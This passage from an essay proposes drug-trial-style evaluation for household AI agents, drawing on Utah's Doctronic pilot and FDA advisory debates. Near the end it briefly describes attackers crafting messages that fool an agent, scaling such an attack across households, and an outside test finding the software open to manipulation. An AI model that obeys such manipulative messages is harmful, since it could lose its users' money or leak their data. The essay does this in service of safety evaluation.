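One household would also produce evidence slowly. If its agent pays ten bills a month, showing that the agent gets fewer than 1% wrong would take about 300 payments without an error, or two and a half years. A company could pool results from many households, but then a family's agent would gain autonomy based on other households' results.

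The certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues avoid the delay by testing an agent before release, but they give it the same rating for all users. Combining the two ideas may be best. The company would first have to show that the agent can pay known bills reliably in most homes. The results of tests with planted errors in each home would then determine whether the agent could pay them there without approval.

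In Weber and Taneja's pilot, another AI model graded the system's answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and it recovered after the system changed how it produced its answers. This suggests that software can detect some drops in quality. But the pilot didn't test whether agents earned more autonomy at the right time, and Weber and Taneja haven't shown that earned autonomy makes agents safer.

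### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A company may change an agent's model within weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Doctronic has already said it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The published results would then describe an older version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Utah's agreement requires written permission to change the proposal, but the three phases don't start again when the software changes.

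The FDA's advisers heard conflicting views on how to evaluate a system that changes constantly. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, wanted developers to test continuously while the FDA audited how they did it. The FDA already has a procedure in which a company plans for updates in advance. An agent company could also keep a random 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks and compare their results with everyone else's, unless the update fixed a security hole.

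An agent's uses are also open-ended, while a drug is approved for a particular purpose. This makes a general agent similar to the version of the chatbot that worried the FDA's advisers most. A regulator could approve an agent's permissions instead of its purposes. For example, an agent that can pay only existing payees has few ways to lose money, whatever the user asks for. But permissions can be dangerous in combination, since an agent that can both read email and post on websites could leak a private message. Three permissions have seven possible combinations and ten have 1,023, so a company could test only the most common or dangerous ones.

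Attackers can learn from an agent's defences and change their methods. The calculation that 30,000 safe users rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 assumes that harm to one household is independent of harm to the others. But an attacker who discovers a message that fools the agent could send it to all 30,000 in one afternoon. The trial would therefore need hired attackers with time to invent new methods, and it should measure how much they could take once they succeeded. A payment limit would still help against an unforeseen attack.

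An outside test in Utah found that the software may be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The state concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. A household agent is more exposed to such manipulation because its typical user receives email from criminals.

Unlike people who take a drug in a trial, the friends and clients who write to an agent's user have not agreed to the risk. Weber and Taneja say companies must settle the rights of the people an agent observes before it starts observing them. Researchers couldn't ask permission from everyone who might email a participant, but they could keep the agent away from the most sensitive messages, offer compensation, and stop the trial after a set amount of harm to outsiders. Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves patients and third parties free to seek legal remedies, though Mello found it unclear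 how far the company would be accountable for injuries.

No agency can require such a trial before a household agent goes on sale. Utah could demand monthly reports from Doctronic because the company wanted relief from rules that let only licensed people prescribe. A company selling a household agent needs no such relief, so a state has little to offer in exchange for data. The chair of the FDA's meeting also said it wouldn't focus on generally available AI tools, even though many people already use them for emotional support.

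Even an agency with authority may decide not to use it. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. Banks might have more immediate influence over household agents, since they could refuse payments from an agent until its maker published trial results. That would give the maker a reason to run the payments part of the trial, but not the parts covering email or files.
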